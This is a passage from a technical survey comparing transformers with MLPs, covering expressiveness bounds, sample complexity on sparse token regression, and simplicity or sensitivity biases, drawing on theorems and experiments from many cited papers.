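However, it relies on incompressible tokens. Words can be compressed because they come from a finite vocabulary. With unlimited precision, a single neuron could store a whole text as the digits of one number. Real networks have limited precision, but the saving is still large. A thousand words from a vocabulary of 50,000 contain at most about 15,600 bits, which would fit into roughly a thousand 16-bit numbers. The amount of information therefore doesn't rule out the layer with 4,000 neurons for text. Later layers would have to unpack the words, which may be very hard, but proving this would take a different argument.

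Nor does a width of $Td$ put the task out of reach. It is only the length of the input, and an MLP about twice as wide can do sparse token selection exactly, as long as no token number is larger than some limit $B$. In its first layer it passes on all the token numbers and computes a gate $g_i$ for each position, which is 1 if the list names that position and 0 if not. (Three shifted ReLUs of a listed position give a bump that is 1 at position $i$ and 0 at every other.) The second layer computes

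$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-B(1-g_i)\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(-x-B(1-g_i)\big)$$

for every number $x$ in token $i$. This equals $x$ when the gate is 1 and zero otherwise, so the output layer only has to add up the results and divide by $q$.

For the input in Wang and colleagues' experiment, with 200 tokens of five numbers and three named positions, this MLP needs about 4,600 neurons and 29,000 non-zero weights. The transformer in the experiment had about 31,500 weights, so at this length it had no advantage in non-zero weights. The advantage appears in longer contexts. With 100,000 tokens the MLP would need about 15 million non-zero weights, while the transformer would need about 140,000 if its codes grew with $\log T$. (If fully connected, even the MLP for 200 tokens would have almost 8 million weights, nearly all of which training would have to bring close to zero.)

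Comparing widths also understates the transformer's size. A head of width $m$ stores $m$ numbers for every token, or $Tm$ in total, which is more than the $Td$ numbers the MLP has to store. The transformer also passes the whole input forward, and weight sharing doesn't reduce the memory needed for intermediate results.

Attention doesn't save arithmetic either. With 100,000 tokens, comparing one query with every key takes about 37 million multiplications, more than twice as many as the MLP's non-zero weights require. If every token has its own query, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) proves, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no algorithm can make this growth much slower for every transformer. When the vectors are short, the time to process $T$ tokens through $L$ layers with $H$ heads each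 must grow almost as fast as $LHT^2$. Sanford and colleagues themselves call transformers "computationally wasteful relative to the number of the parameters".

Their own experiment suggests that width isn't the only obstacle for MLPs. They trained several networks on 1,000 examples of sparse averaging, each with 20 tokens that carried a vector of four numbers. The MLP's hidden layer had 256 neurons, well above the 40 that their bound requires and more than the 80 numbers in the vectors. Only the attention network generalised well. The bound on the first layer can't explain the MLP's failure, though a single hidden layer of 256 neurons may have been too small for other reasons. The MLP may also have had too few examples, given Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues' result on sample complexity.

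### What attention finds hard

Attention compares tokens in pairs, and some tasks need more than that. Sanford and colleagues gave the network a list of whole numbers and asked, for each one, whether it forms a matching pair with another, meaning that their sum is a multiple of some number $M$. With $M=10$, for instance, 3 and 7 match. One attention head with vectors of length 3 can solve this for a context of any length. It represents each number as an angle, so that the dot product of a query and a key is

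$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(x_i+x_j)}{M}\right),$$

which is largest exactly when the pair matches.

Finding matching triples, such as 3, 5 and 2, is much harder. Sanford and colleagues proved that a single attention layer can do it only if the product of its width, number of heads and bits of precision grows almost in proportion to $T$. If the context is split into two halves, each head computes any one output from only a weighted sum of values and the total of the weights in each half, so few bits pass between the halves. But whether a number has two partners, one in each half, can depend on about $T/2$ separate facts about each half, too many to fit into those few bits.

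The same argument applies to the first layer of an MLP, where each neuron also just adds up contributions from the two halves. With limited precision, an MLP therefore needs nearly $T$ neurons as well, so neither architecture has an advantage on this task.

A form of attention that compares three tokens at a time would solve the problem with vectors of length 5, but the computation would grow with $T^3$. Sanford and colleagues doubt that language often needs this kind of attention. A verb's subject and object are usually close by, and a model can link two of the words first and then add the third. They proved that ordinary transformers can efficiently find triples in which two of the numbers are neighbours or all three are close together.

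*Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) proves that a small one-layer transformer also can't compose two functions, that is, look up a value and then use it for a second look-up, even if it calculates with perfect precision. Sanford and colleagues describe a restricted version of the triples task that is hard for one layer but easy for two. They conjecture that the full version stays hard for transformers with many layers. According to *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026), Chen and others (a different group from Chen, Hasan and colleagues) proved the first unconditional lower bound for transformers with several layers in 2025, for a task that composes a series of functions.

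### Newer separations and natural data

*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) compares the architectures on a task where the input is a list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is $-x_ix_j$. The positions $i$ and $j$ are the same for every input, but the network isn't told which they are. The paper proves that a transformer with one layer and two heads can learn this task with a number of trainable parameters that grows only as a power of $\log d$. An MLP needs at least order $d$, since every neuron in its first layer has a weight for each input number.

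This separation concerns weights, not neurons. An MLP with two hidden neurons can represent the label exactly for any $d$:

$$-x_ix_j = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i+x_j)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i-x_j).$$

The small MLP's parameter count includes all its first-layer weights, though all but four are zero. The transformer's count includes only the two query vectors. Han and Ghoshdastidar keep the position codes fixed and build the multiplication of the two heads' results into the output. Their theorem also requires codes with at least $(\log d)^4$ dimensions, which is more than $d$ until $d$ reaches about 5,500 (with natural logarithms). For an input of a million numbers, the two query vectors need about 73,000 parameters, compared with about 2 million for the small MLP. The guarantee may well be looser than necessary, but it shows an advantage only for very long inputs.

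None of these separations concerns natural data. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) comes closest in motivation. It studies inputs where a single token determines the answer, as one word can decide whether a review is positive. Its theory also assumes artificial data, with independent tokens and a fixed length, and the paper acknowledges both as limitations.

On real text, the best evidence that look-ups matter is still gMLP's weakness at answering questions about a passage, which adding a small attention module removed. The width bound can't explain that weakness because it applies only to plain MLPs. Token-mixing MLPs such as gMLP and Mixer carry a separate vector for every token from layer to layer, as transformers do, so they don't have to discard any direction of the input. Most of the direct comparisons with transformers on language have used token-mixing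 MLPs, so the bound doesn't apply to those comparisons.

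## Statistical efficiency: how many examples each architecture needs

A plain MLP can avoid the width bound by being wide enough to carry every token forward, but it may still need far more training data than a transformer. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that, on a family of look-up tasks, the number of examples an MLP needs grows at least in proportion to input length, even if the MLP is infinitely wide. The number a transformer needs on these tasks hardly grows with input length.

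### Sparse token regression

They call the task q-sparse token regression. The input has $N$ tokens. Token $i$ carries a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers and a list $t_i$ of $q$ positions, and the right output at position $i$ is

$$y_i=g\big(x_{t_{i1}},\dots,x_{t_{iq}}\big).$$

The function $g$ is the same for every input, and the network has to learn it from examples. It also has to learn to fetch the tokens on each list. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues assume that a small network can approximate $g$ well, so fetching is the hard part. If $g$ is the average, the task is sparse averaging.

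In the simple version, every token in an input has the same list, so the answer is the same at every position. Suppose the tokens are 5, 2, 9 and 4, each list contains one position, and $g$ multiplies by 3. If every list contains position 3, the answer is 27 at every position. In the general version, the lists can differ. If they contain positions 3, 1, 4 and 4, the answers are 27, 15, 12 and 12.

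The comparison includes bidirectional recurrent networks, which read the tokens one at a time in both directions and keep a running memory called the hidden state. The table gives the number of examples each architecture needs, where "almost independent" means that the number grows only with powers of $\log N$.

| Architecture | Simple version | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Almost independent of $N$ | Almost independent of $N$ |
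| Recurrent network | Almost independent of $N$ | At least some power of $N$ |
| Plain MLP | At least proportional to $N$ | At least proportional to $N$ |

### What transformers and recurrent networks need

The transformer in the proof has one layer and $q$ heads. Each head fetches one token from the list by matching position codes, as in sparse token selection, and the MLP after attention computes $g$. Among all such transformers whose weights stay within a certain overall size, take the one with the lowest training error on $n$ examples. If we also clip its outputs to a fixed range, its expected squared error on new data is at most about

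$$\varepsilon_g+\sqrt{\frac{m\,q(d+q)+q^3+q\,d^2}{n}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $m$ is the number of neurons used to approximate $g$, and $\varepsilon_g$ is the error of that approximation. $N$ appears only in the logarithms.

For $q=1$, $d=10$ and a linear $g$, which two neurons can compute exactly, the numerator is 123. If the hidden factors were 1, reaching an error of 0.5 would take about 500 examples at any length. The hidden factors are probably much larger, so the theorem shows how the number of examples needed grows with $N$ but not how large it is at a given length.

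The abstract states that a one-layer transformer can learn the task "if and only if" it has at least $q$ heads. The "only if" part is weaker than it sounds. For a $g$ that adds up the squared lengths of the named tokens, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that a transformer with $H$ heads has an error of at least

$$1-\frac{(q+d)H}{qd},$$

however much data it has. With $q=10$ and $d=90$ this is $1-H/9$, so three heads leave an error of at least 2/3, but the bound has no force from nine heads upwards. A second result does require all $q$ heads, but only for attention whose scores never compare a token's content with a position code. A plain average needs just one head.

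A recurrent network can learn the simple version because every token includes the list. At each step, the network checks whether the current position is on the list and, if so, stores the token, so it never has to store more than $q$ tokens. The proof also requires that the learned part of each update depend very little on the current memory. In the general version, the output at position 1 may depend on token 900 and the output at position 2 on token 35, so the memory must hold nearly the whole input.

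Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that learning the rule takes weights whose overall size grows roughly as $\sqrt N$. A network can instead memorise $n$ training examples with weights whose size depends on $n$. When $n$ is below some small power of $N$, which the proof doesn't specify, memorising takes smaller weights, so a learner that picks the smallest weights that fit the examples will memorise them.

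### Why even an infinitely wide MLP needs many examples

The bound for MLPs already holds for the simple version with $q=1$. Let the tokens consist of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and let $g(x)=u\cdot x$ for an unknown vector $u$ of length 1. A network that always outputs zero has an expected squared error of 1. For a plain MLP with $n$ training examples,

$$\text{expected squared error}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{n}{Nd}$$

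for at least some choices of $u$. With 1,000 tokens of ten numbers each and 5,000 examples, the error is at least 0.5. Yet $u$ has only ten unknown numbers. A learner that already fetched the right token could find them from ten examples, by solving ten linear equations.

The formula matches the one for a narrow first layer, with the number of examples in place of the number of neurons. In both cases the first layer discards part of the input, but here training is the cause. Suppose training penalises large weights, as it commonly does, by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of their squares to the training loss $L$. Once training has settled, the gradient of the total is zero, so the first-layer weights $w_k$ of neuron $k$ satisfy

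$$\lambda w_k=-\nabla_{w_k}L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{k}^{(i)}\,x^{(i)},$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th training input, with all its tokens end to end, and the $c_k^{(i)}$ are numbers. The second equality holds because the neuron receives the tokens only through the product $w_k\cdot x^{(i)}$, so example $i$ can push $w_k$ only along $x^{(i)}$. Each neuron's weights are therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs. However many neurons there are, the first layer responds to at most $n$ of the input's $Nd$ dimensions.

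With two tokens of one number each and a single training input, (3, 4), every neuron's weights are a multiple of (3, 4), so the first layer passes on only multiples of $0.6x_1+0.8x_2$. If a new input's list specifies position 1, this combination leaves 64% of the variance of $x_1$ unexplained. If it specifies position 2, 36% of the variance of $x_2$ is unexplained. The average unexplained share is one half, which equals $1-n/(Nd)$ with $n=1$, $N=2$ and $d=1$.

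The proof allows any later layers, including attention, and the network can use the lists in any form. The same bound would therefore apply to a full transformer behind a fully connected first layer, so the problem is that first layer and not the lack of attention as such.

A first layer that applies the same weights to every token, as in a transformer or Mixer, avoids this problem because the training data needs to cover only the $d$ dimensions of one token. When $d = 10$, a single training example with ten tokens is normally enough. Mixer's token-mixing matrices may still need more examples.

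### How the result depends on training

The gated MLP described earlier solves this task almost perfectly and fits any training set equally well. Training with a penalty on large weights avoids this solution because the solution needs weights in directions that no training input covers, and these weights add to the penalty without improving the fit.

In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, all of the error is estimation error, but it arises because training tends to reach some good fits rather than others. The claim that MLPs need this many examples "even with infinite compute" therefore applies only to certain learners. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues cover learners that converge under a penalty on squared weights and learners that choose the smallest first-layer weights that fit the training data. Inductive bias is therefore part of their explanation.

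*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) made a similar argument two decades earlier. A learning algorithm is rotationally invariant if applying the same rotation to all training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. Standard gradient training of an MLP has this property if the initial weights come from a normal distribution. Such an algorithm can't exploit the fact that the inputs are separate features, because it would learn equally well from rotated mixtures of them. Ng proved that for every rotationally invariant algorithm, there is a task with only one relevant feature among $D$ on which the algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to $D$.

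Ng trained the same linear classifier in two ways on 100 examples with one relevant feature. With a penalty on the squares of the weights, which is rotationally invariant, the test error approached 50% as the number of features rose to 1,000. With a penalty on their absolute values, which favours weights of exactly zero, the error stayed very low. Both versions could represent the same functions, so the difference came entirely from training.

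In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) extended the argument to architectures. They pointed out that a wide enough MLP can imitate any convolutional network, so any gap must come from the architecture and the training algorithm together. In one of their tasks, the label is a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i\alpha_ix_i^2$, with $D$ unknown weights. A rotation turns this into a general quadratic with products $x_ix_j$ and about $D^2/2$ coefficients, all of which a rotationally invariant learner has to learn. For $D=100$, it needs at least 2,574 examples to reach half the error of always answering zero, whereas a suitable convolutional network needs at most 100.

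Rotational invariance also gives a much larger bound for sparse token regression than the one above. The proof by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues lets the later layers use $u$ and the location of each token's numbers as if training had already found them. A rotationally invariant learner has to find a separate direction in $Nd$-dimensional space for each of the $N$ positions, and an example that names position 3 reveals only one number about the direction for position 3. Even if the learner already had the directions for all the other positions, this one could point anywhere at right angles to them, in a space of $Nd-N+1$ dimensions. The average error is therefore at least

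$$1-\frac{n}{N(Nd-N+1)}.$$

With $N=1{,}000$, $d=10$ and 5,000 examples, this is more than 0.999, and getting down to 0.5 takes at least 4.5 million examples.

A different optimiser can remove this obstacle. Adam, a common choice for training transformers, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which breaks rotational invariance. Li and colleagues show that an MLP trained with Adam still performs the same when its inputs are reordered, as long as the order is the same in training and testing. They prove a weaker bound for such learners. The learner needs at least $D/10$ examples to tell two adjacent white pixels from two with a gap between them in an image of $D$ pixels, while the number a convolutional network needs does not depend on $D$.

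In sparse token regression, an MLP whose training doesn't depend on input order can't learn anything useful about a position that never appears in a training list. If positions 700 and 701 never appear, nothing in the data links the index 700 to the values of token 700 rather than token 701. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 positions, about 37% of positions never appear, so the error is at least about 0.37. With 5,000 examples, the share is below 1%, so this lower bound is close to zero. Changing the optimiser lowers the number of examples an MLP provably needs from millions to thousands, although the true number for Adam may be higher.

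Attention with fixed position codes doesn't have this problem, because it can learn to match the code on the list with the code attached to a token, and this one rule applies to every position.

### How many functions each architecture can represent

Another approach is to count the functions a network can represent, since the fewer there are, the fewer examples it takes to rule out the wrong ones. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, did this for transformers with bounded weights, treating two functions as the same if they differ by less than some tolerance on the training inputs. The logarithm of this count grows only with $\log N$, and so does the number of examples guaranteed to be enough.

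Attention weights always sum to one, so if every score is off by a small amount, the change in the output depends on the largest error, not on the sum of the errors over all $N$ tokens. A longer context therefore adds little to the variety of functions a transformer can represent, and so little to the number of examples it needs. This holds for fixed position codes. If the model learns a separate code for every position, the number of examples needed could grow in proportion to $N$.

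Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of random bits, where the label is 1 if three hidden positions all contain a 1. With 400 bits, a transformer overfitted on 100 examples but learned the rule from 200. The number of examples transformers needed grew more slowly than the length of the input. There are about 10.6 million ways to choose three positions out of 400, and each label provides at most one bit of information, so any unbiased learner needs at least 24 examples.

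But the hidden positions were the same for every input, so the task didn't require look-ups. A linear classifier with Ng's penalty on the absolute values of its weights could also learn it from few examples. Sparse token regression is harder because the relevant positions change with every input.

A newer result does without limits on the size of the weights. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, study the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a network can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no labels by changing its weights. The number of examples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to it. For a transformer with $L$ layers and $W$ weights, they prove that it is at most of order

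$$LW\log(NW),$$

and that some transformers nearly reach this. For a ReLU MLP it is at most of order $LW\log W$. The formulas look alike, but only the plain MLP's $W$ grows with $N$. In the earlier example, doubling the text from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the bound for the transformer block by about 3%, while the bound for the MLP's first layer slightly more than doubles.

The factor $\log N$ is unavoidable here because a single look-up can pick any of $N$ tokens, and a choice among 1,000 tokens can encode almost ten yes-or-no labels. The theorem assumes simplified attention that uses only the highest-scoring tokens. Yang and colleagues also do not address how to find the weights that fit best. A high VC dimension means only that some tasks need many examples, and those tasks may be very different from language.

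### Experiments and natural data

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues trained all three architectures on tokens of ten numbers with a linear $g$ and one position per list. They measured how many examples each needed, averaged over five runs, to reach a test error of 0.7 in the general version and 0.02 in the simple version. The ordering matched the theorems. In the general version, MLPs and recurrent networks needed many more examples as $N$ grew. In the simple version, recurrent networks needed about as many examples as transformers, while MLPs again needed far more for long inputs.

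This is good evidence for the ordering but not for the exact bounds. Every network trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the proof for MLPs doesn't cover AdamW because its updates are not weighted sums of the training inputs. The networks also trained on a continual supply of new examples, so an architecture that learns slowly would appear to need more data even if fewer examples contained enough information. An error of 0.7 is also a loose target if always answering zero gives an error of 1, as it does in the theorem.

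The theorem for transformers concerns the best possible fit within certain limits and doesn't show that training finds it. But for $N=100$, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues found that a trained transformer's attention weights matched the ones in their proof, so the model had learned the rule that compares position codes. The setup made this easier because each token came with the codes of the positions on its list. The researchers expect earlier layers to learn such codes in a real transformer.

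Transformers also need enough data to learn which tokens matter. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial sequences in which the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, some more informative than others. With small training sets, transformers relied only on the most informative group. They began to use the others as the training sets grew.

In text, whether a word matters usually depends on its content, and its position isn't known in advance. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) models this with a task in which the relevant token might be the one whose dot product with a hidden vector is largest, and the network must learn that vector. On a related classification task, *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) proves that in long sequences, attention needs a much weaker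 signal in the relevant tokens than a linear classifier does. Two gradient steps are enough for attention to start picking out those tokens. But an MLP can represent many more functions than a linear classifier can, so this result doesn't show how many examples an MLP would need.

The bounds do not show how much of the gap on language is due to sample complexity. With 1,000 tokens of 1,000 numbers each, $1-n/(Nd)$ reaches zero at a million examples. Badger and Roland trained on 10 billion tokens, enough for ten million separate texts of that length, so this bound would not limit an MLP. The bound from rotational invariance reaches zero only at about a billion examples, but it does not apply to training with Adam. Both bounds assume independent, normally distributed numbers, whereas the words in a text depend heavily on one another.

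On ImageNet, the gap between MLP-Mixer and ViT was mostly estimation error, which comes from training on a limited number of examples. The bound for plain MLPs cannot explain this gap because MLP-Mixer shares weights across patches.

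## Inductive bias: which functions each architecture prefers

MLP-Mixer and ViT reached almost the same loss on the ImageNet training set, but ViT did better on new images. According to the inductive bias account, many functions fit the training examples, and transformers outperform MLPs because the functions they tend to learn resemble the ones behind natural data. This can explain the gap only if transformers tend to learn such functions more strongly than MLPs do, and if that tendency improves performance on natural data.

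Most researchers describe the preferred functions as "simple". This description is informative only if "simple" is defined independently of what networks learn. If it just means "easy for a network to learn", then networks prefer simple functions by definition.

### Measuring a preference

The most common definition uses sensitivity. Take a function $f$ that gives a yes-or-no answer for every string $x$ of $n$ bits, and write $x^{\oplus i}$ for the same string with bit $i$ flipped. The average sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all strings:

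$$s(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big].$$

The table gives its value for some functions of 21 bits.

| Function | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 |
| The first bit | 1 |
| Majority (are there more 1s than 0s?) | 3.7 |
| A random function | about 10.5 |
| Parity of all the bits | 21 |

A sparse function depends on only $k$ of the bits, so its average sensitivity is at most $k$. Sparse functions of long strings therefore have low sensitivity, but a function can also have fairly low sensitivity while using every bit, as majority does.

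Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, measured the preference before and during training. Before training, they gave networks random weights and recorded the sensitivity of the resulting functions. This matters if training resembles drawing random weights until some set fits the data. If two functions fit, and random weights produce one once in a thousand draws and the other once in a million, such a search would return the first a thousand times as often. Real training follows gradients, but they cite evidence that it picks among the fitting functions in roughly similar proportions. During training, they tracked how sensitivity changed, which shows the order in which a network learns simpler and more complex functions.

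### Networks with random weights

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, not with MLPs. When they drew the weights uniformly at random between −10 and 10, transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, and LSTMs far less often. With the smaller initial weights typical in practice, both computed functions of low sensitivity, and transformers had only somewhat lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

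Plain MLPs have a strong preference for simple functions too, as Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift*. They gave MLPs random weights and computed the output at every point of a regular grid, which for two inputs produces a greyscale picture. One of their measures of complexity is the average frequency of the waves that make up the picture,

$$C=\frac{\sum_k k\,a_k}{\sum_k a_k},$$

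where $a_k$ is the strength of the waves with frequency $k$. A smooth picture has a low value and one that looks like static has a high value. Two other measures, based on polynomials and on how well the outputs compress, gave similar results. Virtually every ReLU MLP computed a simple function, whatever its depth and the size of its weights. MLPs with tanh or sine activations computed much more complex functions as depth and weights grew.

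A preference for simplicity is therefore not unique to transformers. If it explains their advantage, their preference must be stronger or for a different kind of simplicity. Teney and colleagues' tests of individual components don't clearly favour attention either. Residual connections and layer normalisation made networks' functions simpler, but MLPs can use both, as the best ones in Bachmann and colleagues' image experiments did. Multiplying internal values with one another, as attention does, made the functions more complex. Transformers with random weights still produced simple sequences, which Teney and colleagues attribute to building blocks such as residual connections and layer normalisation.

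Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, derive a preference from the architecture alone. They count the strings with sensitivity zero, where no single flip changes the answer. For a transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $D$ and random weights, they prove that with probability 1 there are at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

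such strings at every sufficiently large length $N$. With six layers and $D=512$ the exponent is about 37.6, so "sufficiently large" must mean more than about 310 bits, since there are not that many shorter strings of any one length. Majority has an enormous number of strings with sensitivity zero. Parity has none, and neither does the function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. Random weights therefore almost never give a transformer that computes either function at all lengths. This isn't just because most functions are simple. A function chosen at random has only about a 63% chance of having even one string with sensitivity zero.

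The effect comes from averaging across tokens. With $N$ tokens, each typically gets about $1/N$ of the attention, so flipping one bit shifts the final output by order $1/N$ unless layer normalisation magnifies the change. Kövér and colleagues did not study plain MLPs, but the same reasoning suggests that MLPs have a weaker preference. Their first-layer weights usually start at a size of about $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ inputs, so flipping one bit shifts a first-layer neuron by about that much. With 10,000 bits, and ignoring constants, the shift is 0.01 for the MLP neuron and 0.0001 for the transformer's output.

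The abstract describes functions without such strings as "provably unlearnable", but the theorem covers only random weights and very long inputs. In Kövér and colleagues' experiments, transformers reliably learned to return the first bit of strings of moderate length.

### What transformers learn from bit strings

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until both fitted every label. Both models' sensitivity rose during training, so both learned simpler functions first, and the transformers finished with much lower sensitivity. The researchers then trained both models to compute the parity of four hidden bits out of 40. With 30,000 examples, transformers learned it perfectly, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted the training data but did no better than chance on new strings.

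The result was reversed for the parity of all 40 bits, which LSTMs learned and transformers did not. Transformers can represent this function, but *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proved that the weights that do so are isolated. For long inputs, tiny changes to these weights tend to give a function with much lower sensitivity.

Low sensitivity fits these results, but Bhattamishra and colleagues don't think it directly explains the transformers' success on the sparse parity. They also could not say why the LSTMs overfitted. On similar tasks with strings of varying length, transformers and LSTMs did about equally well.

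Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing cause and effect in *Trapped by simplicity*. They computed each label from a clean bit string, then flipped some of its bits before giving it to the network. This noise can make the best prediction simpler than the true rule. Suppose the label is 1 only when three bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.25. If the network receives 111, the chance that the clean string was also 111 is $0.75^3$, or 42%. The best guess is therefore 0 for every input, and a network that learns this will get a clean 111 wrong.

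Peters and colleagues trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but usually failed to recover the true function. This failure alone isn't evidence of a preference, because the true function was often a worse predictor of the noisy data. So the researchers built a case in which the true function and a much less sensitive one were almost equally accurate on noisy strings, and transformers learned the less sensitive one. Rewarding sensitivity in the training loss led transformers to learn the true function, but only for a narrow range of reward strengths.

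This is good evidence that the preference affects what transformers learn, and that it can do harm. But the comparison was again with LSTMs, which failed for a different reason, by memorising the training data.

### Sensitivity on images and text

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to natural data in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*. They added random noise to one image patch or one word vector at a time and recorded how often the prediction changed. They compared transformers with plain MLPs only on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

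| Network | Share of noisy patches that changed the prediction |
|---|---|
| MLP with leaky ReLU | 5.6% |
| MLP with sigmoid activation | 5.1% |
| Convolutional network | 4.5% |
| Vision Transformer | 1.0% |

The transformer was clearly less sensitive than the MLPs, but the convolutional network was only slightly less so. Bachmann and colleagues found that convolutional networks classify images far better than MLPs, so this measure captures little of what gives convolutional networks their advantage.

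On CIFAR-10, Vasudeva and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.5% or less for two Vision Transformers and 8.3% for both ResNet-18 and ConvMixer. ConvMixer divides images into patches as a transformer does but has no attention, so patches alone don't produce low sensitivity. The difference was smaller among large networks trained on ImageNet. A Vision Transformer had a sensitivity of 1.9% and a modern convolutional network 3.4%, though their accuracy was comparable.

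The language tests compared a transformer with an LSTM and did not include an MLP. The models judged whether two sentences, or two questions, have the same meaning. The transformer's predictions changed 0.2% of the time on the sentences and 3% on the questions, while the LSTM's changed 15% and 9% of the time.

Vasudeva and colleagues also tried to separate low sensitivity from sparsity, using a single attention layer. Each synthetic input contained one or more reliable tokens, which always indicated the correct label, and a larger number of tokens that each favored one label or the other. The network could predict the label from the reliable tokens or from the majority of the others. With three reliable tokens and a majority of one, replacing a single token could overturn the majority but could not remove all the reliable tokens, and the network learned to use the reliable tokens. With one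 reliable token and a majority of seven, the majority rule was less sensitive to replacing a token, and the network learned that rule instead. It learned the less sensitive rule in both cases, even when that rule used more tokens.

The proof that a simplified transformer prefers simple functions also applies to very wide MLPs, so it does not distinguish the two architectures. Training in both depends on a similarity score between inputs, and the proof requires only that this score be a function of the inputs' dot product.

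Vasudeva and colleagues lowered their Vision Transformer's sensitivity by penalising it during training or by adding noise to the training images. Both methods made the model better at classifying corrupted images, especially noisy and blurred ones. This links low sensitivity to robustness, which is separate from the gap on ordinary test images.

### Transformers and MLPs on noisy parities

The most direct comparison of the two architectures' preferences is Paren's, from October 2026. Its task is noisy $k$-parity. A hidden list $h$ marks half of the $d$ input bits, and the label is

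$$y=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}h_ix_i+b\Big)\bmod 2,$$

where $b$ is 0 with probability $\alpha$ and 1 otherwise. If $h$ marks bits 1 and 3 of four, the input 1110 has two marked 1s and the correct label is 0. With $\alpha=0.8$, one label in five is wrong. Raising $d$ makes the function more complex, and lowering $\alpha$ makes the labels noisier, so Paren could vary the two separately.

The data contain more than enough information to identify the right list. For $d=22$ there are 705,432 possible lists, but solving linear equations normally finds the right one from about two dozen noiseless examples. Networks trained by gradient descent need far more examples because they don't solve the problem that way.

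Paren trained a three-layer MLP and a three-block transformer to learn parities, with each bit as a token in the transformer, and averaged results over at least five runs. The transformer's accuracy fell less than the MLP's as the labels became noisier, but fell more as the parity grew longer. The MLP often memorised the errors in noisy labels, but with clean labels it made much better use of extra data than the transformer did. After 10,000 training steps on 8,000 examples, both networks reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits. With ten times as many examples, the MLP reached 22 bits, while the transformer got worse. When every batch contained new examples, the transformer failed on parities of more than 10 bits.

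The table shows the transformer's accuracy on noiseless parities of 18 bits. In the "scaled" runs, the number of steps grew with the number of examples, so the network saw each example about 320 times.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training | 10,000 steps: test | Scaled steps: training | Scaled steps: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
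| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

At 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the smallest training set but could not fit the largest, which had 80,000 examples. With 100,000 steps it learned the largest set perfectly, so the more varied data slowed its training but did not limit what it could eventually learn. Starting with a small subset also helped. Of the schedules Paren tried for the 80,000 examples, the best used only a tenth of them for the first 90% of training.

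Paren argues that the slowdown persists even when the number of training steps grows in proportion to the dataset. On 22-bit parities, the transformer reached 90.4% training accuracy with 24,000 examples but only 77.1% with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the higher training accuracy must have been memorisation. Test accuracy was 59.7% with the smaller set and 70.2% with the larger. Paren suggests that varied data make the useful part of each weight update harder to distinguish from noise, but does not test this.

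Other experiments gave the networks shortcuts. Each input contained five short, weak parities that each matched the label 60% of the time and a longer, strong parity that always matched it. A majority vote of the weak parities is only 68% accurate, so a network has to find the strong one to do well. With 8,000 examples, both networks could memorise the training set, and neither learned to use a strong parity of 10 bits or more unless the weak ones had only two bits. When new examples were supplied constantly, the MLP improved and the transformer often got worse. A harder task used five parities, of which the longer ones were more reliable. A small transformer did best on this task with 8,000 examples, at about 78% accuracy, but MLPs did best with large training sets.

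Paren credits a stronger simplicity bias for the transformer's robustness to noise, but the robustness has another possible cause. The transformer trained with dropout and weight decay, which are standard ways to discourage memorising, and the MLP had neither. Having about 35 times as many parameters can't easily explain the transformer's trouble with long parities, since an MLP with about 2,000 parameters learned up to 18 bits from new examples while a transformer with about 40,000 struggled with eight. (Paren notes that this differs from what asymptotic theory about learning parities with attention might suggest.)

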